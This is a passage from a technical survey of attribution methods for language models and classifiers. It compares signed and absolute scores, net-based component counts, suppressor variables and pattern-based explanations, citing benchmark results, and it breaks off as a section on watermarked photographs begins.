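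Cancellation can even occur within one component's effect on one prompt. Suppose a component raises the readout by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 10% gives 0.1. Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, repeats the estimate with the gradient through each layer blocked in turn, then averages the absolute values of the results. Two of the three worst misses they highlight had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so it must have had another cause.

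Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect of adding up scores over token positions. They used attribution patching to score the edges of GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, then ranked the edges in two ways. One ranking adds absolute scores over all positions and prompts. The other adds signed scores over the positions in each prompt, takes the absolute value of each sum, and then adds these values over prompts. Since both take absolute values before combining prompts, any difference between them comes from cancellation within a prompt. As a control, the researchers applied the same rule to three different subsets of the data.

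| Edges kept | Changed by signed sums over positions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

About one in six of the top 1% of edges therefore depends on when the analyst takes the absolute value. This is over four times the change from using different data. The effect is largest at the top of the ranking, where researchers look for a circuit.

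This can be consistent with the 7 to 13% cancellation across positions in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, because that figure is a share of the total size of all scores, while Haklay and colleagues' figure is a share of the edges on a list. For example, one of ten edges might score +6 at one position and −5 at another, while the other nine each score 10 at a single position. The total absolute size is 101, and signed sums keep 91 of it, a loss of about 10%, but the first edge drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If every edge had instead lost 10% of its size, the ranking would not have changed.

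The experiments also differed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* covers five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The original and altered prompts differed at only five positions, and the last of these held 64 to 74% of the total attribution, so there was little elsewhere to cancel it. A task that spreads its computation over more positions could lose more to cancellation.

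Signed sums have an advantage too, because the totals still add up. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing features in diffusion models, uses them for this reason. Merging positions made its graphs about 12 times smaller for image targets and 6 times smaller for text targets. *DifFRACT* acknowledges that a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another can end up with a small merged score, but reports that this did not appear to be the main limitation on the targets it examined.

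Absolute sums have their own bias, because many small effects can outweigh one large one. Haklay and colleagues compared the absolute sum with a rule that uses only an edge's largest absolute score at any position in each prompt. The two rules differed on 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, against 3.6% for the control, so this choice matters about as much as cancellation does. They address this by scoring each position separately. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the resulting circuits were as faithful as position-blind circuits while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. For prompts of different lengths, they group tokens into labelled spans and add signed scores within each span, which again allows some cancellation.

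A change of sign may also be noise. The *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* submission that found unstable signs in GPT-2 also found them in 6.5% of the edges of Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, and suggests that they may indicate unreliable scores. Suppose an edge has no effect and its estimates are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The signed average shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds prompts, but the mean absolute score stays near $0.8\sigma$. A noisy edge can then outrank one with a small but steady effect. Real interventions, as in Kramár and colleagues' procedure, can catch such errors, which otherwise remain in the ranking.

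### Parts that work against the answer

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give a reason to use absolute scores that would hold even if every score were exact and nothing cancelled. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Half of the tasks concerned linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half concerned abilities such as recalling a capital city or tracking objects. The comparison makes sense only if each circuit captures the whole mechanism for its task, so they ranked edges by absolute estimated effect, including edges that harm performance, and kept the fewest top-ranked edges needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 85%.

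The argument rests on the fact that a circuit without its inhibitory edges can have a faithfulness above 1. Hanna and colleagues take such a score as a sign that the circuit is missing edges that work against the task. Every edge in the circuit may be real, but the circuit still describes the model poorly because it predicts more confidence than the model has.

Suppose four edges have effects of +5, −4, +3 and +2 on the readout, and these effects add up, so the full model's readout is 6.

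| Edges kept | Highest signed scores | Faithfulness | Highest absolute scores | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0.83 | +5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | +5, +3 | 1.33 | +5, −4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | +5, +3, +2 | 1.67 | +5, −4, +3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | all | 1.00 | all | 1.00 |

The signed ranking puts the edge with the second-largest effect last, and the circuit overshoots until it includes that edge. The absolute ranking puts the edge second, but faithfulness then drops sharply, and the circuit needs all four edges to reach 85%. Someone who wants the smallest set of parts that produces the answer has good reason to prefer the signed ranking. The MIB benchmark uses signed scores for one of its two measures and absolute scores for the other.

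The first row also shows that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still be incomplete. The one-edge circuit scores 0.83 only because the effects it omits, −4 and +5, nearly cancel. A circuit with similar gaps could pass a threshold of 85%. Hanna and colleagues' case for completeness therefore depends on both the threshold and ranking by absolute size, and even then their circuits omit many weak edges.

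### Showing the sign after selection

Researchers use absolute effect size to choose which parts of a model to examine, and they generally accept that it does not describe what those parts do. Hanna and colleagues note that gradient-based scores rank edges better than they measure the edges' effects. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) acknowledges that an absolute ranking can select connections with opposing effects. It reports that setting the 10,000 highest-ranked weights to zero increased the model's error more than the average control did in 16 of 18 conditions. The selected weights therefore mattered, but removing them together could not show which ones helped and which ones hurt.

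An analyst can select inputs by absolute score and then show the sign of each score. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a plot that sorts inputs by their total absolute score and shows every signed score as a dot. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* describes the same approach, with the mean absolute score as the default order. SHAP's bar plot also shows signs when used for a single prediction.

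The dots can show rare, large effects as well as direction. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) set a bar chart of average effect sizes beside a dot plot for a model of mortality risk in 14,407 people. The dot plot showed that the model assigned men a higher risk than women. It also showed that some abnormal medical measurements greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people but had low average importance. A contribution of 10 for one person in a hundred has the same mean absolute size as a contribution of 0.1 for everyone. The SHAP documentation suggests sorting features by their largest absolute score, rather than the mean, to find such rare effects.

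For a suppressor, though, restoring the sign can mislead readers in a new way. In a dot plot of the two-input example, high values of $x_2$ would always lower the prediction and low values would always raise it. If the model predicted a disease, $x_2$ would look like a protective factor, and an important one because of its 41% share of the absolute total.

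## The case for keeping the sign and counting the net

An analyst can rank components by absolute size to decide which to examine first, but the ranking does not show how many of them a prediction depends on. To get that number, the analyst has to choose a total and count the components needed to reach some share of it. Oskin argues that the usual total, the sum of absolute contributions, makes a prediction look hundreds of times more complicated than it is, and that analysts should use the net instead.

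### Three totals for one prediction

Oskin trained the main model from scratch on the architecture of GPT-2 Small. It has 46,080 components, counting each feed-forward unit and each channel of an attention head as one. A component multiplies a fixed output vector $w_i$ by a number $a_i$ that depends on the input, so its contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$c_i = a_i\,(w_i \cdot v_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the output direction of $t$ relative to the vocabulary's average, with the final normalisation included. There are three ways to add these contributions up:

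$$N = \sum_i c_i, \qquad P = \sum_i \max(c_i, 0), \qquad A = \sum_i |c_i| .$$

$N$ is the net, $P$ the positive part and $A$ the absolute sum. If $O$ is the opposing mass, then $N = P - O$ and $A = P + O$. With the contributions in descending order, $c_{(1)} \ge c_{(2)} \ge \dots$, the number of components that reach 90% of the net is

$$n_{\text{net}} = \min\Big\{ n : \sum_{i \le n} c_{(i)} \ge 0.9\,N \Big\}.$$

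The other two counts replace $N$ with $P$ or $A$, and the absolute count also sorts and adds the contributions by absolute size.

The same contributions can give different component counts, depending on which total the 90% target is based on. Suppose three components contribute +5, +3 and +2, forty contribute +1 each, and another forty contribute −1 each. The net is 10, so the target is 9, and the three largest contributions reach it. The positive contributions sum to 50, so the target is 45, which takes the same three and 35 of the small positive ones, or 38 components. The absolute values sum to 90, so the target is 81, which takes 74 of the 83 components.

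The same thing happens on a much larger scale in the trained model. The medians below cover 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3.

| Total | Components needed for 90% | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive part | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute sum | 23,971 | 52% |

The opposing mass in this model is about twenty times the net at the median, compared with seven times across all eighteen models Oskin studied. Twelve of those came from other developers and had between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Their median counts ranged from 31 to 330 by the net and from 3,291 to 210,394 by the absolute sum. Changing the unit from channels to whole attention heads has a much smaller effect, lowering the main model's count from 53 to 24.

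This criticism applies to counting components until they make up 90% of an absolute total, not to every use of absolute scores. Kramár and colleagues rank candidates by absolute size and then test them by intervention, and Hanna and colleagues stop adding edges when the circuit is faithful enough, so neither uses that cutoff. Oskin also argues for ranking by signed contribution, but that claim needs separate evidence.

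### Removing the top of the list

Adding up contributions cannot show that the prediction depends on the components at the top of the list. Oskin therefore removed the highest contributors by setting them to zero at the position of the prediction, then reran the model. Removing 32 of them changed the median prediction, and removing 128 changed nearly every one. Removing the same number of random components changed at most 5%. For each prediction, Oskin also looked for the smallest number of components, taken in order from the top of the list, whose removal changed the answer. There was such a number for 73% of predictions, and the median was 13.

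Random components are an easy control to beat because most components contribute almost nothing. Comparing with other rankings is a harder test. Oskin defines specificity as the drop in the target's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits, so a high value means that the removal lowered the target's logit more than it changed the others on average.

| Ranking | Specificity, top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
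|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The design of this test puts the absolute ranking at a disadvantage, because removing the negative contributors on its list can lower the score. The result shows that an absolute ranking is a poor way to find the components that support an answer, but not that it fails to find components that influence the answer in either direction. Testing that would require counting rises too. The comparison with activation size is fairer, since that ranking ignores direction, and the signed ranking's lead over it grows as more components are removed.

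The contributions are much less reliable for predicting the effect of removing components. If they predicted it correctly, removing components that contribute 10 in total would lower the logit by 10. Because of self-repair, the actual drop was 42% of the predicted one for the top four components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64. The signed sum exactly accounts for the logit in the original run, but it overstates the effect of these removals by about a factor of two.

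The direction of an effect can depend on how the analyst measures it. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then rescales what is left, which can move all the logits together. Oskin addresses this by measuring the margin, which is the target's logit minus that of its strongest rival. On the released GPT-2, the raw logit and the margin differed on whether a removal helped or hurt in 39% of cases at the median number of components removed, and in 45% at worst. On Oskin's own model, the median rate of disagreement was only 3%.

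### Rebuilding a prediction from eight components

Oskin also ran the test in reverse, keeping a few components at one position, setting all the others there to zero, and checking whether the model still produced the same token. The search for which components to keep usually starts from the shortest run whose removal changes the answer. If the kept components fire too weakly because their own inputs are missing, the search restores the components that supply those inputs. Once the model produces the token again, the search drops every component that isn't needed for it.

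Oskin excluded 12% of the 150 predictions because the token's embedding was enough to produce the same prediction with no components kept. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, with a median set of eight components. Eight random components never reproduced the token. For the twelve outside models, the median set had between two and sixteen components. The rest of the text was processed normally in these tests, so eight components are enough at one position but could not run the whole model.

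These results are good evidence that a small set of components can produce a prediction, but weaker evidence for the signed ranking, because the eight highest contributors reproduced the token in only 7% of cases. Keeping the larger set that accounts for 90% of the net preserved 33% of predictions when Oskin replaced everything else with zeros, 5% with averages, and 3% with values from another input. The sets are also not unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, it succeeded nearly as often, but a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the original ones.

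Setting the other components to zero also makes the task easier, because it removes the opposing mass. Oskin notes that the target's logit can then be higher than in the intact model. A small set that is sufficient under these conditions has not been tested against the opposition in the full model.

### What the opposing mass might be doing

If a few dozen components account for a prediction, the thousands that cancel must have some other role. Oskin interprets most of their activity as upkeep of the residual stream. Every layer has to pass information to later layers and keep many kinds of content separate in a shared space. This activity has no particular relation to the next token, but it still has some projection onto that token's output direction. Across thousands of components, these projections have a large total magnitude, but they nearly cancel when added with their signs.

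Some of the evidence comes from ruling out the alternative that the remaining components prepare information for later tokens. If they did, removing them should harm predictions of those tokens more when the kept set is the circuit for the current prediction than when it is random, or the harm should at least differ. At the current token, keeping only the circuit did a quarter as much harm as keeping only a random set of the same size. Over the next 16 to 512 tokens, the harm was almost the same, with ratios of 0.98 to 0.99.

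Oskin also fitted one fixed linear map per layer to predict the layer's output from its input. A fixed map applies the same transformation whatever the model is about to predict, so whatever it accounts for may be upkeep. At the median, its predictions accounted for 74% of a layer's update. That figure is a ratio of lengths, and its square, about 55%, is comparable to the usual share of variance explained. The map is still a good substitute for a single layer. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction, the model produced the same token in a median of 92% of predictions. Oskin's earlier *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) offers similar evidence. In the first phase of a twelve-layer model's computation, attention wrote at angles of 75 to 96 degrees to the output direction, and a single rotation mapped the model's representations of concepts from layer to layer with an $R^2$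 of 0.93.

Janiak and colleagues studied an example of upkeep in a four-layer model, where later heads erase what an early head wrote. When the researchers stopped the later heads from reading the early head's output, 91% of that output remained in the stream after the later heads' layer, compared with 12% in a normal run. The later heads' negative contributions were therefore mostly a response to the early head. The researchers studied only one such head in one small model, so the example shows that upkeep can produce opposing contributions, but not how much of the total it produces.

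In the most direct test, Oskin checks whether the opposition to a token depends on the model's decision, using pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In the main model, at the position where a token lost, the mass pushing it down was 0.96 times the mass pushing it up. The ratio was 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random word. The first two ratios were within 0.02 of each other in all six models tested, and a search for components dedicated to holding down the losing token found none that stood out from this background. About three quarters of the mass in the main model came from each component's average output, which is the same at every position, but that share was half in GPT-2 and only a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

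The test suggests that most opposition is generic upkeep, but if so, most support probably is too. When the opposing mass is twenty times the net, the winning token's negative mass is 20/21, or about 0.95, of its positive mass, which is close to the ratio for the tokens that lost.

### What the net count leaves out

The net count is small partly because of how it works. It adds the largest positive contributions and stops before it reaches any negative ones, while the target has already been reduced by all of them. The counted components supply only a fraction of the positive part, at least

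$$\frac{0.9\,N}{P} = \frac{0.9}{1 + O/N} .$$

When the opposing mass is twenty times the net, Oskin's 53 components supply about 4% of all the upward push on the token. The other 96% comes from components that the count omits.

As a result, the count can fall when the opposing contributions grow, even if the supporting ones stay the same. The table below keeps the 43 positive contributions from the earlier example and varies the number of components that contribute −1.

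| Opposing components | Net | Count by net | Count by positive part | Count by absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 38 | 56 |
| 40 | 10 | 3 | 38 | 74 |
| 45 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 79 |
| 50 | 0 | undefined | 38 | 83 |

With no opposition, all three counts agree. As opposition increases, the prediction looks simpler by the net count but more complex by the absolute count. This effect does not explain all the differences between real models. OPT, which has the least cancellation of the twelve outside models, also has the lowest net count, 31.

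Oskin reports that the count changes little with the threshold. Compared with the count at 90% of the net, it is 0.75 to 0.82 times as large at 80% and 1.16 to 1.25 times as large at 99%. But at the main model's level of cancellation, moving from 90% to 99% of the net raises the target only from 4.3% to 4.7% of the positive part. The stability is therefore weak evidence of a natural boundary around the circuit. If the analyst kept adding positive contributions, the sum would pass the net and reach about twenty-one times its size.

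Dividing by the net does not remove upkeep from the list either. In the four-layer model, a signed ranking could put the early head near the top and omit the heads that erase its output. The total would be correct, but the early head would get credit for apparent support that did not depend on the prompt.

One way to detect such components is to compare the prompt with a similar one that does not involve the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit backwards through GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task and on matched prompts in which no name repeats. When they traced back from the heads that suppress the repeated name, one head that detects repeated names received 4.39% of the credit on the original prompts and 0.21% on the matched ones. Heads in the first layer received high credit on both sets of prompts, much as a constant bias would. This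 check needs a suitable matched prompt, which is not always available.

The net is also unstable when it is close to zero. Oskin trained several copies of the main model that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. In one of the five that trained successfully, four attention channels wrote large, almost constant values at every position. In that copy, the net was negative for 39% of the paired predictions and the count fell to one or two components, although the copy predicted as confidently as the others. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the net was negative for only 3% and the count returned to 94.

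The problem is worse when a method divides by a net repeatedly. Chen, Plaat and van Stein split each component's credit among its inputs in proportion to their signed contributions $r_i$, and repeat this back to the first layer. If the contributions nearly cancel, the shares become enormous. They prevent this by giving the denominator a minimum size:

$$\max\Big( \big|\textstyle\sum_i r_i\big|,\; \beta \textstyle\sum_i |r_i| \Big).$$

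Chen, Plaat and van Stein checked on 15 short prompts whether removing highly ranked words lowered the target's probability faster than removing low-ranked ones. The ranking passed on 53% of prompts with no minimum, about the rate expected by chance, and on all of them with $\beta$ at 0.2 or more. Oskin's count at the output uses a single sum, so errors cannot build up in this way. But the net there is only about 1/41, or 2.4%, of the absolute sum, far below the smallest minimum that worked in that test. Oskin also applies signed counts repeatedly when tracing each component's own inputs, which expands the 53 components to 736. The signed count is undefined for a third of the feed-forward units in that graph because their net input is zero or negative.

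Finally, the net count doesn't show how the answer would change if the opposition changed. In the example with forty opposing components, removing them would raise the readout from 10 to 50. A model with only the contributions +5, +3 and +2 has the same net and the same count, but no opposition to remove. If the opposing mass is twenty times the net and nothing else changes, reducing it by 5% doubles the readout, and increasing it by 5% brings the readout to zero. Because of self-repair, a real network would not follow this arithmetic exactly, and opposition spread thinly over thousands of components would be hard to remove selectively. But opposition is sometimes concentrated in a few components. Removing Wang's six cancelling heads made the model more accurate, and a count that stops at the strongest supporters would include none of them.

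## The case that an input unrelated to the target deserves no credit

Rankings by absolute size and counts of the net both start from what a model computes. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming, Benedict Clark and their colleagues start from the data instead. Their statistical association property allows an input to be important only if it is associated with the target. For an input $x_j$ and a target $y$,

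$$x_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y ,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The property leaves open how much credit an associated input should get, and whether the model uses it at all.

The argument for this rule is that people misread explanations that credit unrelated inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* points out that if a method marks a brain region as important for predicting a disease, readers will usually treat the region as a correlate of the disease or even a cause. If the model uses the region only to subtract noise, that conclusion is false, even though the explanation describes the model accurately. The rule denies credit to Horst's classical suppressor, but not to every suppressor under Conger's definition, since a net suppressor is correlated with the outcome.

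### From weights to patterns

The weights of a linear model specify how to combine the inputs to extract a signal. Haufe and colleagues distinguish them from the signal's pattern, which shows how strongly and in which direction each input reflects the signal. The two differ because the weights must both amplify the signal and cancel the noise. A single weight does not show which of these it is doing.

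To get from weights to a pattern, write the model's output as $\hat s = w^\top x$ and split the inputs into a part that follows the output and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon .$$

Here $a$ is the pattern. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ removes the remainder and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Because $\hat s = w^\top x$, the left side also equals $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore

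$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} \;\propto\; \Sigma_x w .$$

Up to scale, each input's score is its covariance with the model's output. In the two-input example, let $s$ and $d$ both have variance 1. Then $x_1 = s + d$ has variance 2, $x_2 = d$ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

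The suppressor drops out. It also drops out of Haufe and colleagues' other example, where its weight is positive and twice as large as that of the informative channel:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights, so reading the weights directly does not mislead. Haufe and colleagues note that the inputs in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

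They tested the difference on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. In each of 100 data sets, the signal made up 10% of the mixture, the disturbance 60% and random noise 30%. The classifiers gave large, mostly negative weights to the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These weights were so stable across data sets that they would have been statistically significant.

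| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty that favours zeros | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty that favours small values | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from the same weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The second row matters because a sparse model may still need the suppressor, even though analysts often hope that forcing most weights to zero will leave only the relevant inputs. In real recordings of electrical brain activity, the true pattern is unknown, so Haufe and colleagues checked whether each map could have come from a single source in the brain. For five components, the patterns correlated with the field of such a source at 0.96 to 0.98, while the weights reached only 0.27 to 0.56.

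The simulation also shows that the pattern depends little on the classifier. The covariance of each channel with the class label, which involves no classifier, did as well as the patterns. For a least-squares regression, the covariances and the patterns are the same up to scale, so the pattern describes the data rather than the model.

When the model is not optimal, the pattern can give credit to an input unrelated to the target, which violates the rule that motivates it. Suppose a model ignores $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$. The weights are then $[1, 0]$ and the pattern is proportional to $[2, 1]$. The unused, uninformative $x_2$ gets half as much credit as $x_1$ because the output still contains the noise that $x_2$ records. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that leftover noise has this effect and suggest checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

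### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues worked out what common explanation methods do with a suppressor in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Their test problem has a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two inputs:

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2 .$$

The noise terms are normally distributed with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the label, but $x_2$ helps to estimate the noise in $x_1$. The best linear estimate of $\eta_1$ from $\eta_2$ is $(c\,s_1/s_2)\,\eta_2$, and the optimal classifier subtracts exactly that amount, so its weights satisfy

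$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2} .$$

The classifier ignores the suppressor, $x_2$, when the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. A positive correlation makes the suppressor's weight negative, and a negative correlation makes it positive. The weight also grows in magnitude as the variance of $x_2$ shrinks, because the classifier has to scale $x_2$ up to match the noise in $x_1$. With a correlation of −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative input, so an explanation that showed only the top-ranked input would wrongly show the suppressor.

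The two-input subtraction corresponds to perfectly correlated noise of equal size. The table shows the results of applying several of the methods to it when $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed with variance 1. Methods that explain a single reading use $x_1 = 7$ and $x_2 = 5$, which give an output of 2.

| Method | What it computes | Result for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | −1 |
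| SHAP, treating inputs as independent | Weight times distance from the average | −5 |
| SHAP, allowing for correlation | Average change in the expected output when $x_2$ becomes known | −0.75 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the input's weight is set to zero | 1 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the input's values are shuffled | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Nearest reading at which the output is zero | Moves from 5 to 6 |
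| Pattern | Covariance with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output at each value of the input | 0 |
| FIRM | How much that average varies | 0 |

Two other popular methods give results like those in the top rows. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs near one input, so for a linear model it recovers the weights up to scale. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the input's change from the baseline, which gives −5 here if the baseline is zero.

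Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to using the training data, including the correlations between inputs. That is necessary here but not sufficient, as the second version of SHAP shows. When only $x_2$ is known, the expected output is zero whatever the value of $x_2$. But when $x_1 = 7$ is already known, learning that $x_2 = 5$ lowers the expected output from 3.5 to 2. SHAP averages the two changes, 0 and −1.5, to get −0.75.

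Whether a method passes can depend on small choices. For example, analysts can also use Shapley values to divide up $R^2$. If the analyst fits one model and multiplies each input's standardised weight by its correlation with the target, the suppressor gets zero. If the analyst refits the model for each subset of inputs, the suppressor gets a quarter of the total, because $x_1$ alone explains half of the variance and both inputs together explain all of it.

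The results for pixel flipping and permutation importance cause a further problem, because researchers also use such measures to judge explanations. In this literature, an explanation usually counts as faithful if removing its top-ranked inputs hurts the model's predictions (a different measure from the faithfulness of a circuit). Removing the suppressor $x_2$ does hurt them, so an explanation that gave it no credit would do worse on this test than one that broke the association rule by crediting it.

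The derivations cover a linear problem in which the suppressor is exactly independent of the label. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be fully independent. They say that once a suppressor contains a little of the signal, it is unclear what score above zero would be correct.

### Tests with known answers

A benchmark can check the rule if its designers decide which inputs are related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* does this with artificial 64-pixel images. Each image mixes a signal, which is a fixed pattern whose sign depends on the class, with correlated noise and a disturbance, which is a second pattern whose strength varies independently of the class. The designers set the signal's share of the mix and divide the rest equally between the disturbance and the noise. Only the pixels in the signal pattern count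 as important.

The classifiers are logistic regressions, so none of the methods has to explain a complicated model. The researchers compared the true pixels with importance maps from methods including LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs. Most of the methods could not distinguish the important pixels from the suppressors.

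XAI-TRIS, a later benchmark by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, extends the test to non-linear problems. Gjølbye and colleagues used a version with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which the important pixels form T and L shapes. In the linear task, one class has a T and the other an L. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either added to or subtracted from the background, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign. In the third task, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images.

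Each task has two kinds of background. In the first, the noise in each pixel is independent, so the pixels around a shape don't help a model remove the noise on top of it. In the second, the noise is smoothed, which makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use the background pixels around a shape as suppressors to estimate and remove the noise on top of it.

Two scores compare an importance map with the true shape. One measures how far the importance would have to move to match the shape, and the other measures the share of importance outside it. Both use absolute values, so reversing every sign in a map would not change its scores. The benchmark can therefore show whether a method assigns importance to the wrong pixels, but not whether it gets the direction of an effect right.

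Clark, Wilming and Haufe had already found that simple edge-detection filters, which do not use the classifier, outperformed more advanced explanation methods when suppressors were present. This reflects badly on the explanation methods, but it also shows a weakness in the benchmark, since edge filters can easily find sharply outlined shapes.

### Patterns for non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single set of weights to convert. Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, first uses LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model around the input to be explained. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde y$:

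$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\Pi}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\Pi}(\tilde y) + \lambda} .$$

The subscript $\Pi$ stands for the weighting by distance, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce. The method uses the linear model's output rather than the true label because the aim is to explain the model.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and a label that depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The ideal model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. Its slopes at a given point are

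$$w_1 = s_2, \qquad w_2 = s_1, \qquad w_3 = s_1 - s_2 ,$$

so the gradient credits the suppressor $x_3$ almost everywhere. The pattern score of $x_3$ is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is always zero. (Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with this label on its own, so a strict one-input-at-a-time rule would reject them too.)

That calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, which weighting by distance changes unless the neighbourhood is wide. The two-input example shows by how much. If the weights fall off as a normal curve with standard deviation $h$, the weighted covariance matrix is $(\Sigma_x^{-1} + I/h^2)^{-1}$, and multiplying it by $[1, -1]$ gives

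$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = -\frac{1}{1 + h^2} .$$

With $h = 10$, the suppressor's score is 1% as large as the other input's. With $h = 1$, it is half as large, and as $h$ approaches zero the method returns the original weights. This kind of local explanation can therefore remove suppressors only if it covers a region well beyond the input's immediate surroundings. This works best if the noise behaves the same way throughout the data.

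On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR task. On the task with moving shapes and smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but edge filters did as well or better. In a separate test on the XOR task, independent noise was gradually replaced with smoothed noise, and PatternLocal stayed stable while every other method got worse. This is the most direct evidence that it deals with suppressors. But in the example images its advantage was most visible with independent noise, which contains no suppressors, so part of the gain must have another cause. Averaging over many training images may produce cleaner maps.

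The tuning also favoured PatternLocal in the comparison. The researchers tuned each method's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, by comparing its maps with the true answers on validation images. Someone explaining a real model doesn't have these answers. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several other methods had none.

Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of each image rather than single pixels. The table shows the average distance from the true lesions and the share of importance outside them, first for the whole map and then for only the parts that scored above 0.9 out of 1. Lower values are better in every column.

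| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, top scores | Share outside, whole map | Share outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. Among the top scores, it had the smallest distance of all nine methods, but five methods, including integrated gradients, put less of their importance outside the lesions on average. That share varied very widely between images. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the top scores are the fairer test because people look at the most important regions. PatternLocal improves on LIME, its starting point, but the scans do not show that it is the best method overall.

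### Watermarks in ordinary photographs

The benchmarks show what happens in data designed to contain suppressors. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied what drives attributions in photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of a set of 9,600 images. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, so it carried no information about the label, although a model might need to cancel it where it covered the animal. The third version had no watermarks.

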